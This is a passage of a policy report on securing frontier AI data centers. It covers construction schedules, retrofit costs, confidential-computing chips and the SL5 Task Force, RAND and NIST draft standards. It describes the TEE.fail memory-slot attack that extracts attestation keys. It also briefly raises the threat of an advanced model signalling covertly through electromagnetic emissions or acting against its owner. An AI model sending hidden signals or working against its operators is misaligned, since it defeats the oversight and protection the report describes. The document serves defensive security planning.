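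Many recent projects have been delayed by things other than the building itself. The Information reported delays in getting gas turbines, installing water cooling, connecting to the grid, winning local approval and getting the chips to work. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that Nvidia now promotes its racks by their output per megawatt, treating electricity as scarcer than chips. If a company has to wait a year for a turbine, it probably has time to inspect the building's walls during the wait.

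The fastest projects have less slack. Quartz (2026) reported that Colossus 2 was planned to reach one gigawatt in 12 months. Accreditation that took another 12 to 18 months after that would at least double the schedule. An owner can also lose slack unintentionally, because building shielding or filtering power lines may require the same electricians who are needed to connect the racks.

Delays at the start are especially hard to absorb because every later task has to wait. A SCIF's Construction Security Plan, for example, needs approval before the contract is awarded. An AI company following that rule could write the plan while it negotiated for land and power. If it waited until it was ready to hire a contractor, the approval would delay the whole project. A company building several similar campuses could also reuse most of the plan.

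A campus can open in stages. If a failed inspection holds up one of eight equal buildings, the owner of the example campus loses about $2.7 million a day, compared with $22 million if the whole site is delayed. Putting the most sensitive work in a single building would therefore limit both the hardened area and the losses from any delay.

### Ranking the practices by schedule cost

No source measures how much time each security practice would add to an AI data center, so the order below is an inference. There is some direct evidence for the expensive practices.

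| Practice, cheapest first | Likely effect on the opening date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan written early | None if it is ready before the contractor is hired | Inference, though audits blame late changes for delays |
| Inspection and photographs before walls close | Hours or days per hall | Inference |
| Controlled deliveries and storage | Days, unless the owner rejects a part that is hard to replace | Inference |
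| Vetting the few trades in sensitive rooms | None if it is complete before they arrive; otherwise weeks | Inference |
| US persons only, across the whole crew | Unknown, perhaps weeks | A SCIF builder's account, without figures |
| Full shielding | Weeks or months | Evidence for the money, inference for the time |
| Outside accreditation | From almost none to more than a year, depending on when it starts | Evidence from SCIFs and classified clouds |
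| Cleared workers only | Many months, if it is possible at all | Evidence of shortages on embassy projects, inference for a data center |

Taking photographs before crews close the walls costs little. Adamo Security's *How to cross the finish line with your SCIF or SAPF project* recommends good records as a way to speed up accreditation, though Adamo sells this kind of work.

Controlling deliveries is cheap if the owner limits it to items for the sensitive rooms. SAME describes a stricter version in which every item for a SCIF goes into secure storage after inspection or approval, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers". An owner would need a large warehouse to do this for a gigawatt of equipment. The main risk to the schedule is finding a suspicious transformer or chiller, because a replacement could take far longer than the inspection.

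Vetting a small group should take much less time than vetting everyone. The owner could start with the people who install alarms, close up walls, and connect the network equipment. Defense Department rules already require the US citizens who install alarms protecting classified information to pass a trustworthiness check. Restricting the entire crew to US persons is harder. Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price* reports that such restrictions shrink the pool of workers and affect price and schedule, but doesn't estimate by how much.

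Adamo also warns that TEMPEST work can significantly affect cost and schedule. By the Corps' figures, shielding adds about $350 per square foot to the construction premium, or $350 million for the example campus. If the shielding delayed the opening by more than about 16 days, the delay would cost more than the shielding. The owner therefore has a strong incentive to settle the shielding design before ordering anything else.

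Accreditation time varies the most. An official who approves the plan, visits during construction and reviews records as they arrive might have little left to do at the end, while one who first sees the project when it is finished could take more than a year. Interim accreditation can help by letting the owner install computers before final approval, but SAME notes that everyone entering a SCIF at this stage needs a Top Secret clearance and access to the program, or a cleared escort at all times. An AI company would need to escort the technicians installing thousands of racks, or install most of the racks before then.

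A rule that only cleared people may build the site ranks last because it could slow every task at once. Crusoe thanked 7,000 workers at Abilene alone, and a company cannot grant government clearances. Embassy contractors had trouble finding enough cleared workers for much smaller buildings. Several campuses hiring cleared crews at the same time would probably take workers from one another and from the government's own projects. Domestic SCIFs can be built without this rule, so the difficulty of meeting it is a poor reason to reject the rest of the system.

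### The price of retrofit

Fitting out an existing building is usually the cheapest way to get a SCIF, according to Strategic Solutions Unlimited. The warning that security can't be added later is about data halls full of running chips, which are much harder to convert than an empty building because the owner has to work around the equipment or shut it down.

The amount of demolition depends on what is missing. Area Development reports that adding radio-frequency protection to some existing SCIFs would mean stripping them back to the shell.

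Suppose each building on the example campus has to close for three months. The owner loses $2 billion of computing time whether it closes all the buildings together or one after another. The hardening costs another $1 billion if it is no more expensive than in a new building, so the total is at least $3 billion before any demolition. Adding the same protection during construction would have cost $1 billion if it caused no delay.

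On those figures, and ignoring interest, early hardening saves money if the chance of needing it later is greater than one in three. But if the early work would delay the opening by three months, hardening from the start also costs $3 billion, and the owner might as well wait. The comparison leaves out the harm from theft or sabotage in the meantime, which could easily be larger than any of these sums.

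An owner could reduce the cost by retrofitting the halls when it replaces its chips. The racks have to come out then anyway, so the halls would lose less working time. However, they would run without the extra protection for the first four to six years.

Even $3 billion is only about 6 percent of the cost of the example campus, so price alone would rarely turn an unprotected data center into the "stranded asset" that Edouard Harris warned about. Changing the layout could cost much more. If the owner had to remove one rack in ten to leave more space between the machines and the walls, it would need somewhere else to put $4 billion of equipment. Fixing suspected tampering could also cost far more, as it did at the US embassy in Moscow.

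## The argument for building fast

A three-month delay could cost the owner of a one-gigawatt campus about $2 billion, and some people argue that it would also harm the country. The strongest form of their argument is that America's lead in computing power matters for national security and could disappear in months. Strict building rules, they say, would send construction to less secure countries or help rivals who have no such rules. They also argue that encryption and secure chips could provide much of the protection a trusted building offers, and that most data centers serve ordinary customers who don't need intelligence-grade protection.

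No company appears to have made this whole argument in public. AI companies have asked for faster permits and more electricity, but that doesn't mean they reject SCIF rules. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft SL5 standard, although Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

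### Whether the lead could disappear in months

In *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, compared with 14 percent in China. They argue that a country without enough computing of its own would depend on foreign providers, who could cut off its military in a crisis. They also think a clear lead makes AI safer, because a close race tempts democracies to cut corners on safety.

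The fear is that China can build faster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that an American data center takes about three years from groundbreaking to a working AI supercomputer, while the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend" (Paoli, 2025). Huang sells the chips that go into these buildings, and the fastest American sites take less time than he said. The first building at Abilene took 16 months. But local opposition is growing in the United States, and CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) found little of it in China. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) says that the election of a Democratic governor in Texas, where Stargate has three of its seven sites, has made policy there less certain.

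AI companies worry most about electricity. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the White House that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. Anthropic made a similar comparison in its own 2025 proposals. *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also says that China may be better placed to expand in the long term.

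However, power plants add AI capacity only if there are chips to run, and China is short of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its AI chip production at 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025 and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. They think China already has more than enough power and land for every chip it can make. These figures leave out chips that China buys abroad, so a change in export policy could affect the balance much faster than a change in building rules.

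As a rough calculation, suppose American computing capacity doubles every year and security work delays every new site by three months. At any given time, the country would have about 16 percent less capacity than without the delay. Based on 2025 shares, its lead over China would fall from about 5.4 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. A one-year delay would cut the lead in half.

Three months would therefore be a real loss, but the United States would still be far ahead. A few months could matter more to a single company with a close competitor. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a company with more computing power can train a better model, win more customers and use the model to help develop the next one. Their concern is that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian states, and they don't call for the whole industry to speed up.

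### Whether strict rules would move construction abroad

American companies are already building in the Persian Gulf. According to Latitude Media, xAI had announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia by November 2025, and Microsoft had promised to spend $15.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates. RAND has warned that a shortage of power in the United States could push more companies abroad and increase the risk of theft.

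Hardening a data center in Texas might make it safer, but even an ordinary one there might be safer than any in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that a host government could use its own laws to make a company hand over data, or use the data center as leverage in a dispute. The Cipher Brief expects American involvement in a planned campus in the Emirates to attract Russia's intelligence services. The danger may not keep companies away. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran's March strikes on Amazon's data centers did not end the region's AI ambitions.

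The Institute for Progress, a think tank, favors building data centers in the United States partly because American intelligence and security agencies can then help protect the models. Strict rules could leave the models less protected if they drove projects overseas.

Most of the evidence for the argument for building fast concerns power shortages, not security rules. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt American data center is worth about $10 billion over its life. As a rough comparison, hardening such a site would cost about $100 million, assuming $1,000 per square foot and the same hardened area per megawatt as the one-gigawatt campus.

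| Change | Cost to a 100-megawatt US site |
|---|---|
| Hardening, with no delay | $100 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Hardening plus a three-month delay | $278 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |

Hardening with a three-month delay would cost the owner less than losing its state tax breaks, so it probably wouldn't drive many projects abroad. A one-year delay might, since in the financial model it drops the United States to fifth place as a location, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The ranking is tentative, as its creators acknowledge, and it is based on a 100-megawatt site, which is no longer large enough for frontier training. Still, it suggests that officials who want to keep projects at home should worry more about slow approvals than about the cost of hardening. Offering faster permits in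 return for security could offset some of the delay.

Some of the displaced projects might go to Finland or Canada, which are much less exposed to attack than the Gulf. Washington could also apply its rules to American chips wherever companies install them. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have done something like this by requiring data center providers to track and report where they deployed advanced chips and closed model weights. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* criticized the rule as highly interventionist and said some of its limits defied market logic. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

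Restrictions on Chinese equipment are a current example of security rules that could slow construction. In 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the power grid and gave the Energy Department authority over some purchases. According to China Money Network's *U.S. Data Center Vulnerabilities Exposed Amid Chinese Power Equipment Reliance* (2026), analysts warn that costs will rise and shortages will worsen if Western suppliers can't replace Chinese ones quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that buyers in North America already wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes five years. A rule that made an owner replace a transformer could delay a site by years.

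If only one American company hardens its buildings, it pays for security that its American competitors do without. A rule for all American companies would remove that disadvantage, although Chinese companies would still not have to follow it.

### Whether secure chips could replace a trusted building

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing aims to protect the weights during use by running the work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the machine that even its administrators should not be able to read. The large cloud companies have promoted confidential computing for AI since 2024, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. If chips could keep the weights secret from everything around them, it would matter much less who built the data center, though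 the companies don't appear to claim that confidential computing makes secure construction unnecessary.

The SL5 draft describes an AI chip that could do this:

1. The manufacturer embeds a secret identity key in the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and records cryptographic fingerprints of what it has loaded.
3. It signs this record with a protected key. The process of proving its identity and condition in this way is called attestation.
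4. The model's owner checks the signed record from another location. If it shows a genuine chip running approved firmware, the owner sends the encrypted weights.
5. The chip blocks the rest of the server from its working memory, then decrypts the weights and starts computing.
6. It encrypts everything it sends out, including data for other AI chips.

A tap on a cable or a device hidden in a network switch would then collect only encrypted data, so protecting the weights wouldn't depend on trusting the electrician who laid the cable. This would prevent much of what a spy on a construction crew could do to steal a model.

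Current products fall short of this design. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that commercial designs exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks they are meant to stop. Manufacturers therefore don't promise to protect against someone who opens the server and attaches a device to it.

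Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix demonstrated such an attack in *TEE.fail*. They put a small device between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, SC Media explains, so the same data written to the same place looks the same each time. The researchers could use these repetitions to extract secret keys, including those used for attestation.

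An attacker with an attestation key can make an untrusted machine pass as a secure one. The researchers told SecurityWeek that this also breaks attestation for Nvidia's chips, because those chips rely on the main processor. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes, though the attacker also has to compromise the core of the operating system. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

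A worker pouring concrete could not reach the servers' memory slots, because the servers arrive later. Rack integrators, installers and repair technicians could, and at Abilene the first racks arrived while the building was still under construction. Secure chips and a secure room work best together, because the chips limit what a device in the wall can collect and the room keeps people away from the memory slots.

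| Attack | Protection from current secure chips |
|---|---|
| Tapping a cable | Good, if the chips encrypt that link |
| Reading memory through a compromised operating system | Fairly good, though researchers keep finding flaws |
| Fitting a device to a memory slot | Broken for the latest Intel and AMD systems |
| Picking up stray signals from a working chip | Little, so the SL5 draft also requires shielded racks |
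| Tampering with the chip itself | Outside commercial threat models |
| Shutting off power or cooling | None |

Chips can be made more secure. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the server's main processor. However, Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that AI companies have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still planning the chip, so an owner can't count on them for a building that opens next year. But the owner will probably replace the chips every four to six years and can install more secure ones then, whereas the walls may stay as they are for decades.

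The SL5 draft calls for a simpler defense, hardware that caps how fast data can leave the area holding the weights. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy out, which gives the owner time to notice. The cap works even if a thief has broken the other defenses, unless someone has hidden another route for the data in the building.

None of this would stop a saboteur from disabling the pumps. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to separate work, but says that comprehensive security has to include them all. Chips can provide some of the protection that a trusted building gives to model weights, but for now a trusted building is still necessary.

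### Which workloads need protection

In October 2025 Lehane wrote that more than 800 million people used OpenAI's tools every week, most of them for free. Much of the world's AI capacity handles such everyday use, and few of these users' conversations would interest a foreign intelligence agency.

Estimates differ on how much capacity goes to everyday use. The International Energy Agency concluded in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference", which means running a finished model. Brookings cites this alongside a McKinsey projection that inference will overtake training in 2027 and an August 2025 study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear. In an earlier article, IFP thought a roughly even split between training and inference was most efficient. Companies also use inference for their own research, so not all of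 it serves customers.

The exact share has limited importance because the machines that answer ordinary questions also need the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the same model whether it was being used to design weapons or to help with homework. The need for protection depends mainly on the model's value and much less on who is using it.

The SL5 draft follows this principle. It puts training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, because these activities all need direct access to the weights. Less risky models can run elsewhere, as can experiments designed by an AI system that don't need the system's weights.

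The case for building most capacity quickly is therefore strongest when a company keeps its best model for its own use. The draft mainly concerns an AI lab close to automating its own research, whose best model may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Such a lab could keep that model in a few hardened halls and serve customers older or smaller models from ordinary buildings. If it sold its best model to everyone, the same weights would be in every data center serving that model, and hardening only the training site would leave the other copies exposed.

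Operators like to move work to wherever there is spare capacity, but with the halls divided this way, they couldn't move the best model into an ordinary hall without weakening its protection. They would also have to decide how many hardened halls to build long before knowing which models would need them. Even so, this division is the most persuasive part of the argument for speed, because it would let a company build most of a campus quickly while still strictly protecting its most valuable model.

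### Theft and slower construction

The main reply to the argument for speed is that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. But losing a model to theft is different from falling behind in construction. A rival that steals a model catches up at once, but it gets no chips to run the model on, and its copy becomes outdated as the victim develops better models. Building faster gives a rival capacity it can use for years, though it still has to develop its own models.

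A simple calculation can compare the two. Suppose a company leads a foreign rival by *L* months and hardening would delay it by *d* months. The chance of theft is *p* without hardening and *q* with it, and a theft wipes out the whole lead. Hardening then preserves more of the expected lead if:

(*L* − *d*) × (1 − *q*) > *L* × (1 − *p*)

With a nine-month lead and a three-month delay, hardening that reduces the chance of theft to 10 percent is worthwhile only if the chance was above 40 percent before. With a one-month delay, the threshold falls to 20 percent. If hardening causes no delay, any reduction in risk helps.

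These chances have to include theft by every route. A secure building does little to stop someone who hacks an employee's account, so on its own it might reduce the chance of theft only from 40 to 38 percent. That would justify a delay of about nine days. If Gladstone AI is right that foreign spies have already penetrated the labs, the companies should deal with that first.

The formula leaves out money, sabotage and any harm the thief could do with the model. A stolen model could be dangerous even if the victim stayed ahead, and running it for a few hacking operations would take far fewer chips than serving millions of customers. Anyone worried mainly about misuse should therefore accept a longer delay than the formula implies.

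Better information on a few points could change the balance:

| Question | Would favor speed | Would favor hardening |
|---|---|---|
| How long does security work delay the opening? | Many months | Not at all, because the site is waiting for power anyway |
| How are thieves most likely to get in? | Through networks and staff | Through suppliers, builders or technicians |
| How many AI chips can China get? | Enough to close the gap soon | Too few to threaten the American lead |
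| When will chips resist physical attacks? | Before the site opens | Years after it opens |
| Where will the best models run? | In a few halls | In most data centers |
| Where would displaced projects go? | To less secure countries | To close allies, or nowhere |

Companies could test for themselves whether the security measures cause delays. The owner of a campus with several similar buildings could apply the measures to one of them and see whether it opened later than the rest.

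## Security standards written for AI data centers

An AI company that wants a few hardened halls has to give its architect a specification, but ICD 705 is poorly suited to data halls. IAPS found no security standard specifically for AI data centers and urged Western governments to develop one in phases, beginning with current best practice. Several organizations are now working on standards, but only one of the public drafts describes the building in any detail, and no law requires companies to follow it.

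### The SL5 Task Force's first draft

That draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The task force began in March 2025 and includes security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data center companies. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of a standard for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale.

Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard to withstand an operation equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers would have expertise years ahead of anything public and could use access their government had built up over decades. Such an attacker could buy a subcontractor and use it to bid for work on the site.

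The Security Level 5 (SL5) task force wants AI labs to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of reaching SL5 within six months of choosing to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the time as three to six months. It also warns that, on the current path, labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

A large new data center takes about two years to build, so a company that wants to switch to SL5 in six months must already have a suitable building. Work on a new site opening at the end of 2028 would have to start around the end of 2026. The first version of the standard therefore focuses on what a company must plan years ahead, mainly its buildings, chips and staff. Thiergart and colleagues write, as Harris and Harris do, that companies can't retrofit these on short notice, but they offer no new evidence.

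Most of the draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalog of security controls. NIST leaves blanks in many of the controls for each organization to fill in, and an overlay fills them in for a particular use. For example, one control calls for entry vestibules at locations the organization chooses, and the SL5 overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area. A company that already uses NIST's catalog can see what it would have to add.

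The catalog doesn't directly cover building a secure room, so Thiergart and colleagues wrote a separate section on facilities, based on ICD 705. They plan to base later versions of the whole standard on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle Secret information. A company that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still have much more to do.

### Red Zones and Black Zones

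The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which are hardened areas where a company may process or store protected AI information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. The same building can contain both.

Any machine that can reach the protected information over a network has to be in a Red Zone, even if it holds none of that information. A researcher's computer in San Francisco would need SCIF-style walls around it if it had such a connection. This rule partly protects the training methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found scattered across AI companies' offices.

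Pumps, chillers and transformers could be in a Black Zone if their controls had no path to the protected information. Thiergart and colleagues want the standard to keep systems available as well as secret, but the Red Zone rules would do little to keep a saboteur away from this equipment. They have also left open how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

Isolated Weight Enclaves add a further layer of protection for the weights of the most valuable models. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and a company may not connect two enclaves directly by network. Anything too large for the cap on outgoing data must travel on encrypted drives. A company that trains one model across several sites might have to stop doing so, or send each day's updates between sites on physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues suggest only as a speculative possibility.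 Because the owner can't connect a second site directly later, it has to decide early how much computing the hardened space must hold.

#### Which parts of ICD 705 apply

Thiergart and colleagues require "an applicable subset" of ICD 705, and the subset depends on which threats a company is most concerned about. A company worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys would have a different subset from one also worried about sabotage, stolen research or an AI model acting against its owner.

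The draft does not list the rules in each subset, so two companies could both claim to follow it and build noticeably different rooms, much as two SCIFs can differ depending on who approves them. Thiergart and colleagues also think that SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705, with extra overlays for AI data centers.

In several places the draft is stricter than the rules for SCIFs inside the United States:

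| Feature | SCIF in the United States | SL5 Red Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding against stray signals | If a specialist recommends it | Always |
| Soundproofing | Relaxed where nobody discusses secrets | Normal or higher SCIF rating |
| Entrances | One main door with an approved lock | A vestibule at every entrance and exit |
| Cables leaving the area | Physical protection for unencrypted traffic | Physical protection for all Weight Enclave traffic |
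| People inside | Cleared, or with a cleared escort | Vetted to the company's highest level, in pairs |

#### The building

A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and openings for air, power and fire suppression may not weaken it. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must stay shut and have shielding. These rules resemble those for SCIFs, but the soundproofing requirement makes less sense for a data hall. People are unlikely to discuss secrets among noisy servers, so a company could reasonably ask for an exception.

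Shielding would cost much more. The draft requires radio-frequency shielding and power conditioning for every Red Zone and asks builders to include both during construction as far as practicable. Equipment must use wired connections, so an owner could not install wireless temperature or leak sensors in the hall.

Computers that run protected models in a Weight Enclave also need shielded racks. These must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The racks can isolate machines from others in the same room and provide a second barrier if the room's shielding fails. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced model could vary its computer's electromagnetic emissions to send covert messages, which would make shielding useful even without a spy on site.

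They have not decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, or whether a Weight Enclave should have its own rack, room or building. The second choice greatly affects cost because it determines how much space the owner has to harden.

The alarm rules follow ICD 705. A data hall is closer to open storage than closed storage, so guards would have five minutes to respond and would probably need to be on the campus. An owner might argue for the 15-minute limit if the hall had another layer of security around it.

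Cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of a Red Zone need hardened conduit and alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. On a campus with several buildings, crews would ideally lay this conduit while the ground is already open for construction. An owner who waits until SL5 is urgent might have to dig up an operating site.

The rule requires a vestibule at every entrance and exit, with two interlocking doors, sensors that detect a second person following the first, and a check of at least two forms of identification. Designers would therefore have to work out how to get a packed server rack or a replacement pump through one.

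#### The people inside

The task force created five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, to use in place of government clearances. People with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, but everyone else, including outside technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company must log what they do. Two authorized people must be present in the zone at all times.

Keeping two people in one Red Zone around the clock requires 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees, before allowing for holidays or escorts. A campus with several separate Red Zones would need that many for each.

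Applicants fill in a private version of the SF-86, the government's questionnaire for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the applicants and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited and that companies may need the government's help. They are also unsure how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

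The escort rule applies to the facility "where the system resides", so it arguably doesn't apply until the company installs the system. If so, an electrician who would need a constant escort after installation could work alone in the same room before it. Whether the draft closes this gap depends on its rules for construction.

### The draft against the three-part test

The draft largely meets the first part, a building specification. It covers all six sides of the room, openings, alarms and signal leakage. Its main weakness is that each company can choose a different subset of ICD 705's requirements.

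#### Builders and materials

The draft is much weaker on the second part, a controlled building process. The facility section has no rules on who may build the Red Zone, how to store wallboard or who should watch the site at night. The closest rules are in the sections on buying equipment and managing suppliers:

- Main contractors must pass security requirements on to relevant subcontractors, and the company must also look into suppliers further up the chain.
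- The company must screen people with access to critical components or to the places where suppliers develop hardware, including key staff at system integrators.
- It must inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.
- It must keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how critical they are.
- It must test a sample of AI chips before accepting them.

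A company following these rules could catch a tampered server or a dishonest employee at a rack integrator. It could also treat the controller on a cooling pump as critical hardware and inspect it the same way. But the guidance is about computer hardware and does not mention concrete, wallboard or the building trades. Its contract terms cover AI chips and shielded racks, not construction.

The draft's summary describes only the finished building, but a company could take rules for the construction process from ICD 705 itself. Under the draft, companies are to build Red Zones to ICD 705 and its subordinate standard, which together require a Construction Security Plan, control of the site and, generally, US builders. A company would have a controlled building process if its "applicable subset" included those rules, but not if it followed only the summary. Adding a sentence to the next version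 that makes the Construction Security Plan mandatory in every subset would remove the doubt.

The six-month goal makes this more important. A company might build a Red Zone in 2027, use it for ordinary work, and decide in 2029 that it needs SL5. It could vet staff and change network settings within six months, but it could no longer reliably find out who worked behind the walls during construction. The facility section does not require the company to keep records of those workers.

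#### Self-accreditation

The draft fails the third part of the test, independent accreditation, because it makes the company's own chief security officer or Site Security Manager the accreditation authority. The Site Security Manager could therefore both carry out the security plan and approve the result, and would be under heavy pressure to let the building open because delays are so expensive.

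Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Their choice of self-certification is practical, since government accreditation requires a sponsor and typically takes far longer than the six months the task force allows for reaching SL5.

If an outside assessor followed the project from the start, only a short final inspection could remain for the six-month period. The draft neither requires nor forbids involving an assessor that early.

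### The June update and AI705

The March text appears to have changed little so far. According to Thiergart and colleagues, a preview copy of the web version, dated June 4, 2026, describes the standard as having 43 controls in 10 groups and still calls it the first revision. The site's facility section, the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, has the same wording as in March, including on self-accreditation.

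The task force is also working on a more specialized document. At a NIST workshop on July 23, 2026, Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, presented AI705, an overlay on ICD 705 for frontier AI data centers. The title of his talk refers to "Nation-State Secure Work Areas and Emanation Protection" (NIST, 2026), which suggests a focus on signal leakage and the rooms where people work, not on the people who build those rooms.

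AI705 does not appear to have a public text, and its title is weak evidence of what it requires. It could solve the problem with builders without any new rules, because an overlay normally keeps the original requirements unless it changes them. ICD 705's Construction Security Plan and rules on workers might therefore carry over. When the text appears, it will be important to check whether those rules remain and who accredits the building.

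### RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation

At the same workshop, RAND presented a standard for SL3, the level meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees. NIST's agenda lists the talk, by Jair Aguirre, but gives no details, so it is unclear whether the standard covers construction. An SL3 standard might leave out most construction security measures, because a criminal group is much less likely than a state to plant someone on a building crew and wait two years.

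The agenda lists no standard for SL4, the level meant to stop most operations by state-backed groups. An owner who thought SL3 too weak and SL5 too expensive might therefore have to combine parts of both.

In August, RAND published a more ambitious design in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which describes SL5 sites that companies could build now with proven technology. Two years earlier, RAND had judged SL5 impossible to achieve. The new design has a narrower purpose, because the sites would run finished models and not train new ones. They would divide the computer systems into strictly separate parts and use one-way data devices and mathematical methods to check that critical parts work as intended.

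RAND describes these sites as purpose-built and recommends them for national security and emergency response. The design would not directly help a company with a half-finished training campus, but it suggests that SL5 may be easier to reach at a site with a limited function than at one where researchers constantly run new experiments.

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation looked instead for gaps in standards that companies already use, including SP 800-53, the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a type of audit report that technology companies often show customers. The foundation found these standards effective for the environments they were designed for, but none was designed for training frontier AI models.

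Its main finding about buildings is that data center standards rarely call for enough protection against signal leakage unless the site is classified. It also finds that physical attacks, and attacks on power and cooling controls, matter more when the attacker is a capable state. An ISO certificate is therefore weak evidence that a data hall could resist a foreign intelligence agency.

The foundation concluded that AI labs and data center operators must either treat an AI site like an ordinary one or invent their own controls, with no consistent basis for assessing them. An outside assessor would also lack an agreed standard to inspect against. The foundation recommended overlays on existing standards, and the SL5 Task Force published such an overlay the following month.

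The foundation also points out that AI hardware has few suppliers, so buyers have little leverage. This is a problem for the SL5 draft, which asks companies to negotiate security features with chip manufacturers years in advance. Construction terms may be easier to negotiate than chip features because owners have many more wallboard suppliers and general contractors to choose from, although skilled electricians are harder to replace.

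### The federal government's standards

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. This recommendation is in a section on data centers for military and intelligence use, so agencies could fulfill it with a standard that covers their own sites but not private companies that train models for commercial customers. Because the plan is a policy document, it directs agencies but doesn't require companies to change their buildings.

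#### NIST's draft and its missing half

NIST released SP 800-239, its draft analysis of AI data center security, on July 27, 2026, and accepted comments until September 25, according to Guo and Tomlinson. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly produced the draft.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* covers only the computing environment, which Guo and Tomlinson call the "AI data center" for convenience. Someone who skipped the introduction might think from the title that a data center following the draft's advice was secure as a whole. The draft's four "zones" (computing, data storage, access and management) are parts of a computer system, whereas the SL5 draft's zones are physical areas with walls.

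Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay. They look for threats that the earlier work doesn't cover and suggest possible solutions. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the threats include insiders, customers who share the same machines, undetected data corruption and tampered firmware. Some of these could begin during construction. For example, a technician could alter a server's firmware while installing it. The draft covers the firmware but not how the technician got into the building.

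The NIST draft is meant to lead to guidelines and is not a standard that an inspector could use. Even the final version would be voluntary for private companies. A classified AI data center would not automatically have to follow it either, because NIST's standards apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems agree.

Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, the supply chain and other subjects to a companion effort they call a "correlative initiative". Federal rules on construction would most naturally go there. However, they describe the people it covers as personnel "involved in operations", which might not include builders.

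*Securing AI Data Center* (2026), NIST's announcement for the July workshop, is more encouraging. It describes the workshop as part of NIST's work on AI data center standards and lists facility construction among the topics, along with supply chain and personnel security. The organizations that know most about secure construction are at least taking part. The Defense Department's supercomputer modernization program helped organize the workshop, and two of its staff led a discussion on facilities. An official from ODNI, which issued ICD 705, gave the opening remarks.

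Tomlinson also presented an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" for CAISI at the workshop. The framework may be the plan to connect the computing guidelines with the companion effort, but the agenda gives only the title. He led the session on construction and physical security, where one speaker discussed the gaps between older building practice and AI infrastructure.

#### Section 1513

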